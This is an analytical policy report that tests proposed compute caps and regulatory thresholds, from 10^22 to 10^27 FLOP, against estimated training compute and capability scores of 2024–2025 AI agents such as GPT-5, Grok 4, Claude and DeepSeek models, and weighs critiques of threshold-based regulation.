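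*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system of chip-level limits, chip registries and export controls that could halt training above a set level. It is less clear whether the paper would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. It mentions that figure as an example of an "initial ceiling" in regulatory proposals, and crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban, which is probably right, since Koopmanschap worked on both papers. The proposal is meant to prevent cyberattacks, AI help with biological weapons, and loss of human control. Agents could contribute to any of these, but the proposal has no separate rule for them.

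*A Narrow Path* is a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, and require licences for training from 10^25 FLOP and for speeds from 10^17 FLOP per second. ControlAI, a campaign group, describes a similar licence in a policy brief, under which a developer that wants to train above 10^25 FLOP must first present a detailed plan for reducing the risks. Miotti had earlier helped to draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which put the ban at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in *A Narrow Path*.

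The other 10^27 cap is the only one whose author discusses autonomy at length. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and running a system faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, and require reporting from 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP per second. He expects this to prevent runaway superintelligence, but concedes that a compute limit, "unless it is quite low", probably won't prevent less extreme systems that could still badly disrupt society.

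Aguirre therefore relies on two other tools for agents. The first is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if nobody proves the developer was careless. This would apply to systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. The second is a set of risk tiers. A system strong in two of the three properties would need registration before training and an approved safety case before release. A system strong in all three would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training starts.

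Aguirre would exempt models from the liability rule below some compute level, which he puts at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP for training. If a government chose that maximum, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every open-weight agent of 2025 would qualify on training compute, and GPT-5 probably would too. The government would have to set the level much lower to avoid exempting most of the agents that the rule might otherwise have covered. The risk tiers have no such exemption and could treat open-weight agents strictly, because Aguirre wants regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

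### The caps against the record

The table applies each cap to eleven working agents, assuming the cap had been in force worldwide since the start of 2024 and counted all of a model's training compute. It also includes 10^26 FLOP, which no proposal uses as a cap, because the American laws use it as a threshold.

A cap stops a model if the whole plausible range for the model's training compute lies above the cap, and allows it if the whole range lies below. For closed models, the range extends a factor of three above and below the estimate, or less where a remark about cost or a better estimate narrows it. For the Chinese open-weight models, it runs from the published pre-training compute to twice Epoch AI's estimate, to allow for post-training that the estimate may miss. For OpenAI's two open-weight models, it is calculated from the reported chip-hours, assuming a wide range of chip utilisation.

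| Agent | Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Range (10^25 FLOP) | 10^24 cap | 10^25 cap | 10^26 cap | 10^27 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 3.6 | 1.2 to 7 | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | 1.1 to 10 | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 1.7 to 15 | Stopped | Stopped | Uncertain | Allowed |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 5 to 20 | Stopped | Stopped | Uncertain | Allowed |
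| GPT-5 | 6.6 | 2.2 to 20 | Stopped | Stopped | Uncertain | Allowed |
| Grok 4 | 50 | 17 to 150 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Uncertain |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.85 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.88 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.84 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.33 to 0.84 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
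| gpt-oss-20b | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A factor of three understates the uncertainty in the training compute estimates for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which Epoch AI labels "speculative". Using the range Epoch AI gives for that label would make Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 uncertain under every cap except 10^24 FLOP.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not definitely have stopped any of these agents. Grok 4 would have exceeded it only if its true training compute was at least twice the estimate. All six closed agents exceed the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so their developers would have had to apply for a licence under *A Narrow Path* or report their compute under Aguirre's plan. A regulator could have refused a licence, but only for a reason other than the amount of compute.

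Grok 4 is the only agent that a cap of 10^26 FLOP would clearly have stopped. It is uncertain whether the cap would have stopped three others, including GPT-5. Enforcing it would have required the developers' own records, because outside estimates cannot settle those three cases.

The 10^25 cap would have stopped all six closed agents in the table and allowed all five open-weight ones. The strongest agent it would have allowed is DeepSeek-V3.2, which is within a point of Grok 4 and about three points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index. The best legal model at the end of 2025 would therefore have been roughly level with the best closed models of the previous spring and summer. OpenAI's o3 would also have been illegal if Epoch AI is right that it used more than 10^25 FLOP. There is no estimate of training compute for Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest time horizon of the year.

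A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed only one of these agents, the coding agent gpt-oss-20b. Even at their full rated 16-bit speed, the chips that trained it would have performed fewer than 10^24 operations in the hours that OpenAI reported.

A cap's starting date matters as much as its threshold. Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025, and it would not ban models that already existed. They count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose parameters are public. If governments had adopted the treaty the day it was published, it would have stopped almost none of the agents in the table.

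### Illegal runs and unreachable abilities

The table shows which training runs would have exceeded each cap. A developer facing a cap would have trained a different model, so the table does not show which abilities would have been out of reach.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released two days before GPT-5. It scores about nine points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had little reason to put its best work into a model it was giving away, so it could probably have built a better one under the same cap.

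A developer could also have divided its compute differently. Aguirre expects that companies with a fixed compute budget would use about half for general pre-training and half for making the model very good at a narrower range of tasks. Under a 10^25 cap, each half would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than Kimi K2 used for pre-training, and the half for reinforcement learning would be about 25 times as much as DeepSeek added to turn V3 into R1. Software repair is an obvious choice for the second half, because a program can check the answers. A cap could therefore push developers towards coding agents.

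They could also have waited. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. GPT-5's estimated compute is 6.6 times the 10^25 cap, so matching it under the cap would take

ln(6.6) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 1.7 years

which would mean the spring of 2027. Under a cap of 10^24 the gap is a factor of 66, and the wait is about 3.8 years. In practice DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched GPT-5 after eight and a half months, with an estimate just under 10^25 FLOP. The threefold trend comes from research published in 2024, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning, so it may be too slow for agents.

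The caps may also have stopped more agents than the table shows. GPT-5 already existed when DeepSeek built V4-Pro. If Chinese developers learned from the answers of closed models, or from seeing what was possible, a cap that prevented the closed models would have slowed the open ones too. The table would then understate the effect of a 10^25 cap on open-weight agents, even though each of their training runs was under that limit.

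Aguirre's counting rule would add a teacher model's training compute to that of any model distilled from it or trained on its synthetic data. Combined with a 10^25 FLOP cap, the rule would have stopped any open-weight model trained on the output of a leading closed one. At his own cap of 10^27 FLOP, the rule makes no difference to the agents in this report, because even a student of Grok 4 would probably stay below the cap.

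A 10^25 FLOP cap would probably have delayed agents at GPT-5's level by nine months to two years. The lower figure is the delay that occurred when developers could learn from closed models, and the upper one comes from the older trend. A 10^24 cap would have delayed them longer, perhaps by two to four years, though no developer has yet shown what its best effort at that scale could produce.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better training methods would otherwise weaken the cap every year. At a threefold efficiency gain each year, a model trained at the 10^24 FLOP cap two years after the treaty began would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.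 Their treaty would ban research that advances general AI and allow only approved training methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP. A ban on research is a much heavier demand than a ban on large runs.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead lower the cap as methods improve. An expert panel would test new models on a broad set of abilities and tighten the limit when a model matched earlier models' abilities with less compute. That keeps the cap useful for longer, but each cut makes more training illegal and the cap harder to enforce.

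### Limits on post-training

A cap on new training does little about the large models that already exist. Somebody could download one and use reinforcement learning to make it a better agent, which might take a small fraction of the original compute. The separate 10^23 FLOP limit in the MIRI treaty is meant to prevent this.

The 10^23 FLOP limit would have blocked several of the steps that produced the agents of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that DeepSeek added about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to V3 to make R1, twice the limit, and about 9 × 10^23 in all to reach V3.2. The $1 million of reinforcement learning that Amodei mentioned would have been about seven times the limit. Most companies that adjust a model to their own documents would stay well below it, since 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000 at the price used earlier.

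The post-training limit would be difficult to enforce because the treaty requires monitoring only for groups of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At that speed, the chips would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks and could repeat R1's post-training in about five months, but would need two years to reach the 10^24 cap. They cost around $500,000 in 2025.

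The limit also does not cover scaffolds, because its definition of training includes only processes that change a model's parameters, and the treaty excludes prompting from the methods it restricts. The gains from SWE-agent in 2024 involved no training, so a post-training limit would not have affected them.

### Limits on running speed

Reasoning models use much of their compute after training. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning to such models while lawmakers still assumed that progress came from larger pre-training runs. A limit on speed addresses the compute that a training cap does not count.

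Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would not have affected an ordinary coding agent. It is aimed at enormous systems that think much faster than people can follow, and it applies to a whole system, including all its connected models and software. A model the size of Kimi K2 uses about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP to write a token, so an agent writing 100 tokens a second uses 6.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second. The limit would allow about 16 million such agents to work together. Even if reading long transcripts multiplied the compute a hundredfold, it would allow 160,000.

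The limit of 10^19 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* could matter more, because it would also restrict training if regulators applied it to training clusters. It equals about 10,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed. A cluster that size would take more than three years at full speed to reach the plan's training cap of 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it would need about six months for a run the size of GPT-5's and four years for one the size of Grok 4's. If applied this way, the speed limit would have stopped Grok 4 in practice, although the training cap might not have.

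### What a low cap would cost

A compute cap applies to a model whatever its purpose, so the 10^24 cap that stops almost every agent in the table also stops every new general model trained with as much compute, including those used for translation, teaching or answering customers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty gives up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They consider this worthwhile because they think the alternative carries a serious risk of extinction, so someone who thinks that risk is much lower will probably not find the treaty worthwhile.

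Developers would also be supervised well below the cap, which would be a heavy burden for a university laboratory. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 at the earlier price. For any larger run, a developer would have to hand over its training code and give inspectors access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the training site.

The treaty lets its technical body exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it judges safe, and these may exceed 10^24 FLOP. Specialised scientific models often need very little compute anyway. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the level at which monitoring begins.

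Existing general models would also remain in use. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth without anything bigger. But Webb assumed companies could keep refining models of that size. A cap of 10^27 would allow this, while the MIRI treaty would forbid most of it, because the treaty limits post-training to about 0.5% of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

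Low caps are also the easiest to break in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. One classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of the smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, and 1,000 perform about 10^24. A developer could therefore break a 10^24 cap in a building that looks ordinary from above, though it would still have to obtain the chips and keep its staff quiet.

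## Setting a threshold from a forecast of capability

A cap can fail even if every developer obeys it, because the number may be wrong. The choice of 10^26 FLOP in 2023 depended on forecasts of how much compute developers would use for their next models and of what a model of a given size could do. The officials behind the executive order relied mostly on the compute forecast, since they wanted a figure between GPT-4 and the next generation. A government that wants a cap to prevent a particular ability, such as autonomous software work, also has to forecast ability correctly.

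### How large the next models were

If the compute of the largest models had kept doubling every six months after GPT-4, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP in the spring of 2024. Grok 3, the first model above that line in Epoch AI's data, came out about ten months later than that, in February 2025. Its size fits the trend better than its date does. Growing GPT-4's compute fourfold a year for 23 months gives

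2.1 × 10^25 × 4^(23/12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

and Epoch AI has published estimates of both 3.5 × 10^26 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3.

Release dates also lag behind training. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. Epoch AI's August 2026 capability table lists the model at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the figure estimated from its test scores and close to the estimate based on hardware evidence. If the listed figure is right, OpenAI passed 10^26 within months of the date the trend implied, while the executive order was still in force.

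The number of models above the threshold is harder to predict. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the largest training run of each future year from spending on chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then spreads the year's other models below the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counts those above the threshold. A model and its later post-trained versions count as one. In the median projection, 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

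Judging by the known models, the projection for the start of 2026 was too high by about six. Epoch AI's capability table gives figures above 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 would be a fourth, based on a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 in Epoch AI's separate list of large models. All four came out in 2025. In tests on past data, the method's two-year predictions missed by an average of five models a year.

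At least four models have exceeded the line, but the full count is unknown because the leading closed models of 2026 have no public estimates of training compute. For the median projection to come true, about 26 more models would have to exceed the line by the start of 2027. The conservative scenario has about 10 models by then, so it would take only six more, which the undisclosed models of 2026 could easily supply. But that scenario was based on the assumption that spending on chips would level off after disappointing progress. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has instead grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

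Much of the new computing power evidently went into other things. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the big companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that a company should be sure of its methods before it commits to a long and costly run. Epoch AI's projection did not account for better algorithms or the growing use of compute to run models, because the researchers had little evidence on how either would affect training.

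The forecast of training run sizes was therefore roughly right about the largest run up to early 2025, but it probably overestimated how many companies would follow. Its accuracy since then is unknown. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth Epoch AI assumed, the largest run would have reached about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP by August 2026, but the largest public estimate is still 5.0 × 10^26, for Grok 4.

### What the same compute bought

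The capability forecast did much worse. The next table lists five models with nearly the same estimated training compute, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and their scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24, speculative | 119.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 130.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.0 |
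| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 143.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.6 |

The scores span 27 points, more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Release dates explain only part of the spread, since Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the updated R1 came out less than eight weeks apart but differ by 11.5 points. So even a regulator who knew exactly how fast methods were improving could not have predicted how capable a model a particular developer would train with 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

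Large models were no more predictable. Grok 3 scores 139.1. The original DeepSeek-R1, released four weeks earlier and trained with about a hundredth of the compute, scores 139.7. This comparison favors R1, which reasons at length before it answers, while the version of Grok 3 in the table does not. But DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which like that version of Grok 3 answers without long reasoning, was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 137.1, two points below Grok 3.

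### A cap worked out from the first agent

Suppose that in October 2024 a government had wanted to prevent any new model as capable as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two years. It would start from the compute of that model and allow for better methods:

cap = C ÷ (r^T × m)

Here C is the training compute of the first agent, r is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match it, T is the number of years the cap should last, and m is a margin for error. With Epoch AI's imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a threefold yearly fall and no margin, the cap is

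3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3^2 = 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Sonnet may have been trained with less compute than estimated, in which case matching its capability would also take less. Dividing by 2.2, the mean error of imputed estimates, lowers the cap to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares both caps with open-weight models that matched or beat Sonnet on at least one measure. Sonnet scores 134.3 on the index and 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

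| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Evidence that it matched Sonnet | 4.0 × 10^24 cap | 1.8 × 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Index 139.7 | Allowed | Stopped |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | SWE-bench Verified 65.8% | Allowed | Stopped |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | About 5 × 10^23 | SWE-bench Verified 60.7% | Allowed | Allowed |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Index 141.0 | Stopped | Stopped |

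Without a margin, the cap would have failed after three months instead of two years. R1 used about a tenth of Sonnet's estimated compute, a reduction that should have taken 2.1 years if the compute needed fell threefold each year. The failure is narrow, though, because one estimate puts R1's reinforcement learning at a fifth of the compute of V3's pre-training, which would bring the total to almost exactly 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 was also a general model, whereas Moonshot promoted Kimi K2 for agent work. K2 fits under the cap too, and it came out nine months after Sonnet.

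The cap with the margin did better, and would have stopped every closed agent with an estimate and every open-weight one in the table except gpt-oss-20b, which was released after nine months. The evidence for gpt-oss-20b is OpenAI's own test score. Independent scores for other models have been around 12 points lower than their developers' figures, and a similar drop would put gpt-oss-20b level with Sonnet.

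The forecast's starting figure was misleading, as was its yearly rate. Anthropic may have used far more compute to train Sonnet than a model of that ability required. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so it had probably settled on its methods, or already begun training, when Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. The compute required was therefore probably well below Sonnet's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the start. A regulator who sees only the first model to reach a capability learns an upper limit on the compute required.

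The starting figure has changed as well. Epoch AI's capability table lists the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter less than the estimate used here. With that figure, the cap would be 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly what Kimi K2 used for pre-training. In 2024, a government without access to Anthropic's records would have had even less information, because Amodei did not comment on the model's cost until January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1.

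Published estimates of the yearly fall also vary widely. Epoch AI's projection cites a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold.

| Assumed yearly fall in compute needed | Two-year cap (FLOP) | Same cap with a 2.2-fold margin (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
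| 5.3-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^21 |

The highest cap in the middle column is about 1,100 times the lowest. Only the cap in the 60-fold row would certainly have prevented the training of gpt-oss-20b, and it would also forbid training runs costing about $14,000.

Lower caps also stop more models that lack the ability in question. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 127.5 on the index, seven points below Sonnet, yet both caps would have stopped it. The cap with the margin would also have stopped Google's Gemma 3 27B, which took 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 131.1. That cap would have stopped these weaker models while allowing gpt-oss-20b.

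In one respect, this test understates how well a cap would work, because a cap from October 2024 might have prevented o3 and other strong models that OpenAI had when it built gpt-oss-20b. This matters less for R1, since DeepSeek could still have learned from o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, before the hypothetical cap began. The test also overstates how well a cap would work, because no developer had a legal reason to get the most out of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas all of them would have tried to under a real cap.

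### The case against thresholds and the reply

Policy writer Dean Ball predicted much of this in 2024. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that governments had settled on compute because they needed a simple number to make AI visible to the state. His main objection was that compute is a cost, so companies try to reduce it even without a rule, and a threshold gives them another reason. Banking rules in the United States, by contrast, depend partly on a bank's size, and companies generally want to grow.

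Ball thought the pressure to be efficient came from both ends of the industry. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies had to economise because they had few chips, while a small gain in efficiency could save the largest companies millions of dollars. One of his examples was a Cohere model that came out a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

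He concluded that regulators had two bad options. If they raised the threshold as the largest models grew, smaller companies would soon reach the same abilities below it. If they left it at 10^26, it would eventually cover much of the industry and impose heavy costs without evidence of harm. He favored keeping reporting rules for the very largest models and otherwise relying on existing law, technical standards and shared testing methods.

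The record strongly supports Ball's first prediction. DeepSeek had limited access to chips and matched the general ability of much larger models within months. OpenAI also cut the compute for its flagship in 2025, when no American threshold was in force, so the cost of compute and the shortage of chips were evidently enough reason to use less. His second prediction has not come true so far. Only four models are known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, though other companies may have crossed that line without announcing it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028. Ball also assumed that the largest companies already tested their models thoroughly, but this is a weak argument against a reporting rule, because the rule would let the government check whether they do.

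*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) attacks the link between compute and ability more directly, arguing that the FLOP figures in law have "no basis in outcomes or technical reality" and that data matters as much as model size. In one of its examples, a model with 170 million parameters scores 81.7 at outlining objects in images, while a general model with 3 billion scores 73.4. The paper also reports that researchers cut the operations needed for a standard image-recognition task by 42% in less than a year while improving accuracy.

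These examples are weak evidence about agents. The image-recognition figures measure the operations needed to classify one picture, not training compute. A specialized model outperforming a general one at a narrow task also does not show that a small model can do many kinds of work. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b are much better evidence for the claim.

A further objection is that developers can replace training compute with compute at the time of use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold rule imposes duties on running a model. The paper suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. The hundredfold saving is illustrative, and the true figure probably varies widely between tasks.

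Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this, because a threshold used only to select models for inspection doesn't have to be based on a prediction of when agents will appear. Heim and Koessler would also let a government require precautionary safeguards above a compute level, provided it can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

As a filter, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP was still too high in 2025, because it probably missed GPT-5. The European threshold of 10^25 would have covered the closed agents whose training compute had been estimated, but missed the open-weight agents, which generally matched their abilities several months later. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking. A regulator that tested the closed models would therefore have had about half a year's warning before anyone could download a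 model with similar abilities.

That warning is useful only if the government can act on it, such as by repairing vulnerable software before the open-weight models arrive. The filter also depends on the developers of the largest models staying ahead. If a developer with little compute took the lead, it might not have to report the first dangerous model.

### What each remedy must forecast

Critics and defenders of a fixed compute threshold have proposed several ways to improve on it, which differ in what a regulator has to know in advance. The table shows how GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would have been treated under each proposal, assuming Epoch AI's compute estimates are correct.

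| Rule | What the regulator must know or predict | GPT-5 (August 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10^26 FLOP | Size of the next models | Missed | Missed |
| Line at a tenth of the largest run | Size of the largest run so far | Narrowly covered | Missed |
| Line at 10^26 FLOP, adjusted for efficiency | Yearly improvement in methods | Covered | Missed at a 3-fold rate, covered at 5.3-fold |
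| Capability test | How much better tools and post-training will add | Covered | Covered |
| Company revenue above $500 million | Which companies will build dangerous models | Covered | Depends on DeepSeek's revenue |

A regulator could set the threshold at a fraction of the training compute of the largest model that exists when each new model is released. This requires no forecast of capability and keeps the regulator's workload steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would cover about 15 models a year, and one at about a third would cover 7.

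The models a threshold covers depend on how far it is set below the largest known model, which in the summer of 2025 was Grok 4. A threshold at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, just below GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25. A threshold at a third would have been about 1.6 × 10^26 and would have missed both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would also let one company change the rule for everyone else. If xAI had trained a model with 4.6 times as much compute a year after Grok 4, the threshold would have risen to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-5 would no longer have been subject to oversight, even though it was no safer. A cap defined this way is circular, because the cap itself limits how large the largest model can be.

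**Compute adjusted for efficiency.** Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" a better guide to risk than a raw FLOP count, but harder to measure. It is the amount of FLOP a model would have needed with the methods of a base year. If the base is October 2023 and efficiency improves threefold each year, GPT-5's 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP becomes about 4.6 × 10^26, well above the 10^26 threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2's 4.2 × 10^24 becomes about 4.2 × 10^25, still below it.

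The conversion uses an average rate, so it understates the effective compute of models from unusually efficient developers. V3.2 comes to 1.4 × 10^25 effective FLOP at a 1.8-fold rate and 1.4 × 10^26 at a 5.3-fold rate. A regulator could measure a model's own efficiency by testing it, but only once the model is finished, when the regulator could test its capabilities directly.

Better methods also reduce the hardware a developer needs. *The Closing Window* warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If the compute needed to match Sonnet fell threefold a year from 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it would reach that level in early 2032. If it fell sixtyfold a year, it would have reached that level in the autumn of 2026, yet gpt-oss-20b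 took at least 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The highest estimates of the yearly fall are therefore a poor guide to agents so far.

Testing a model directly avoids inferring its abilities from compute, but the result holds only for the tools, instructions and running time the tester used. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's coding score about ninefold without any training, so a test in early 2024 with the weaker setup would have been badly out of date within months. A tester therefore still has to forecast how much other people will later get out of the same model, though this is a smaller forecast than predicting ability from compute.

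Someone also has to choose which models to test. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. It lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. A government agency could plausibly test 55 models, but testing several hundred would probably require short automatic tests. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, and with the number of users to catch widely used models that are not especially large.

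**Company-level tests.** A revenue threshold depends on a forecast about companies instead of models. Companies rarely try to earn less to avoid a rule, but the threshold works only if dangerous models come from companies with high revenue. It might have missed both DeepSeek and Moonshot.

A cap is harder to fix than a filter because it has to work before training starts, when there is no model to test. A government could shorten the forecast by resetting the cap each time a model reached the capability with less compute. If it aimed to stay one year ahead, again assuming that the required compute falls threefold a year and leaving no margin, the cap would have been 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2024. After R1 in January 2025, the starting point would have fallen to 3.5 × 10^24 and the cap to about 1.2 × 10^24. After gpt-oss-20b in August, the cap would have fallen to about 1.7 × 10^23, roughly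 one-seventieth of its level ten months earlier. A run of that size costs about $240,000.
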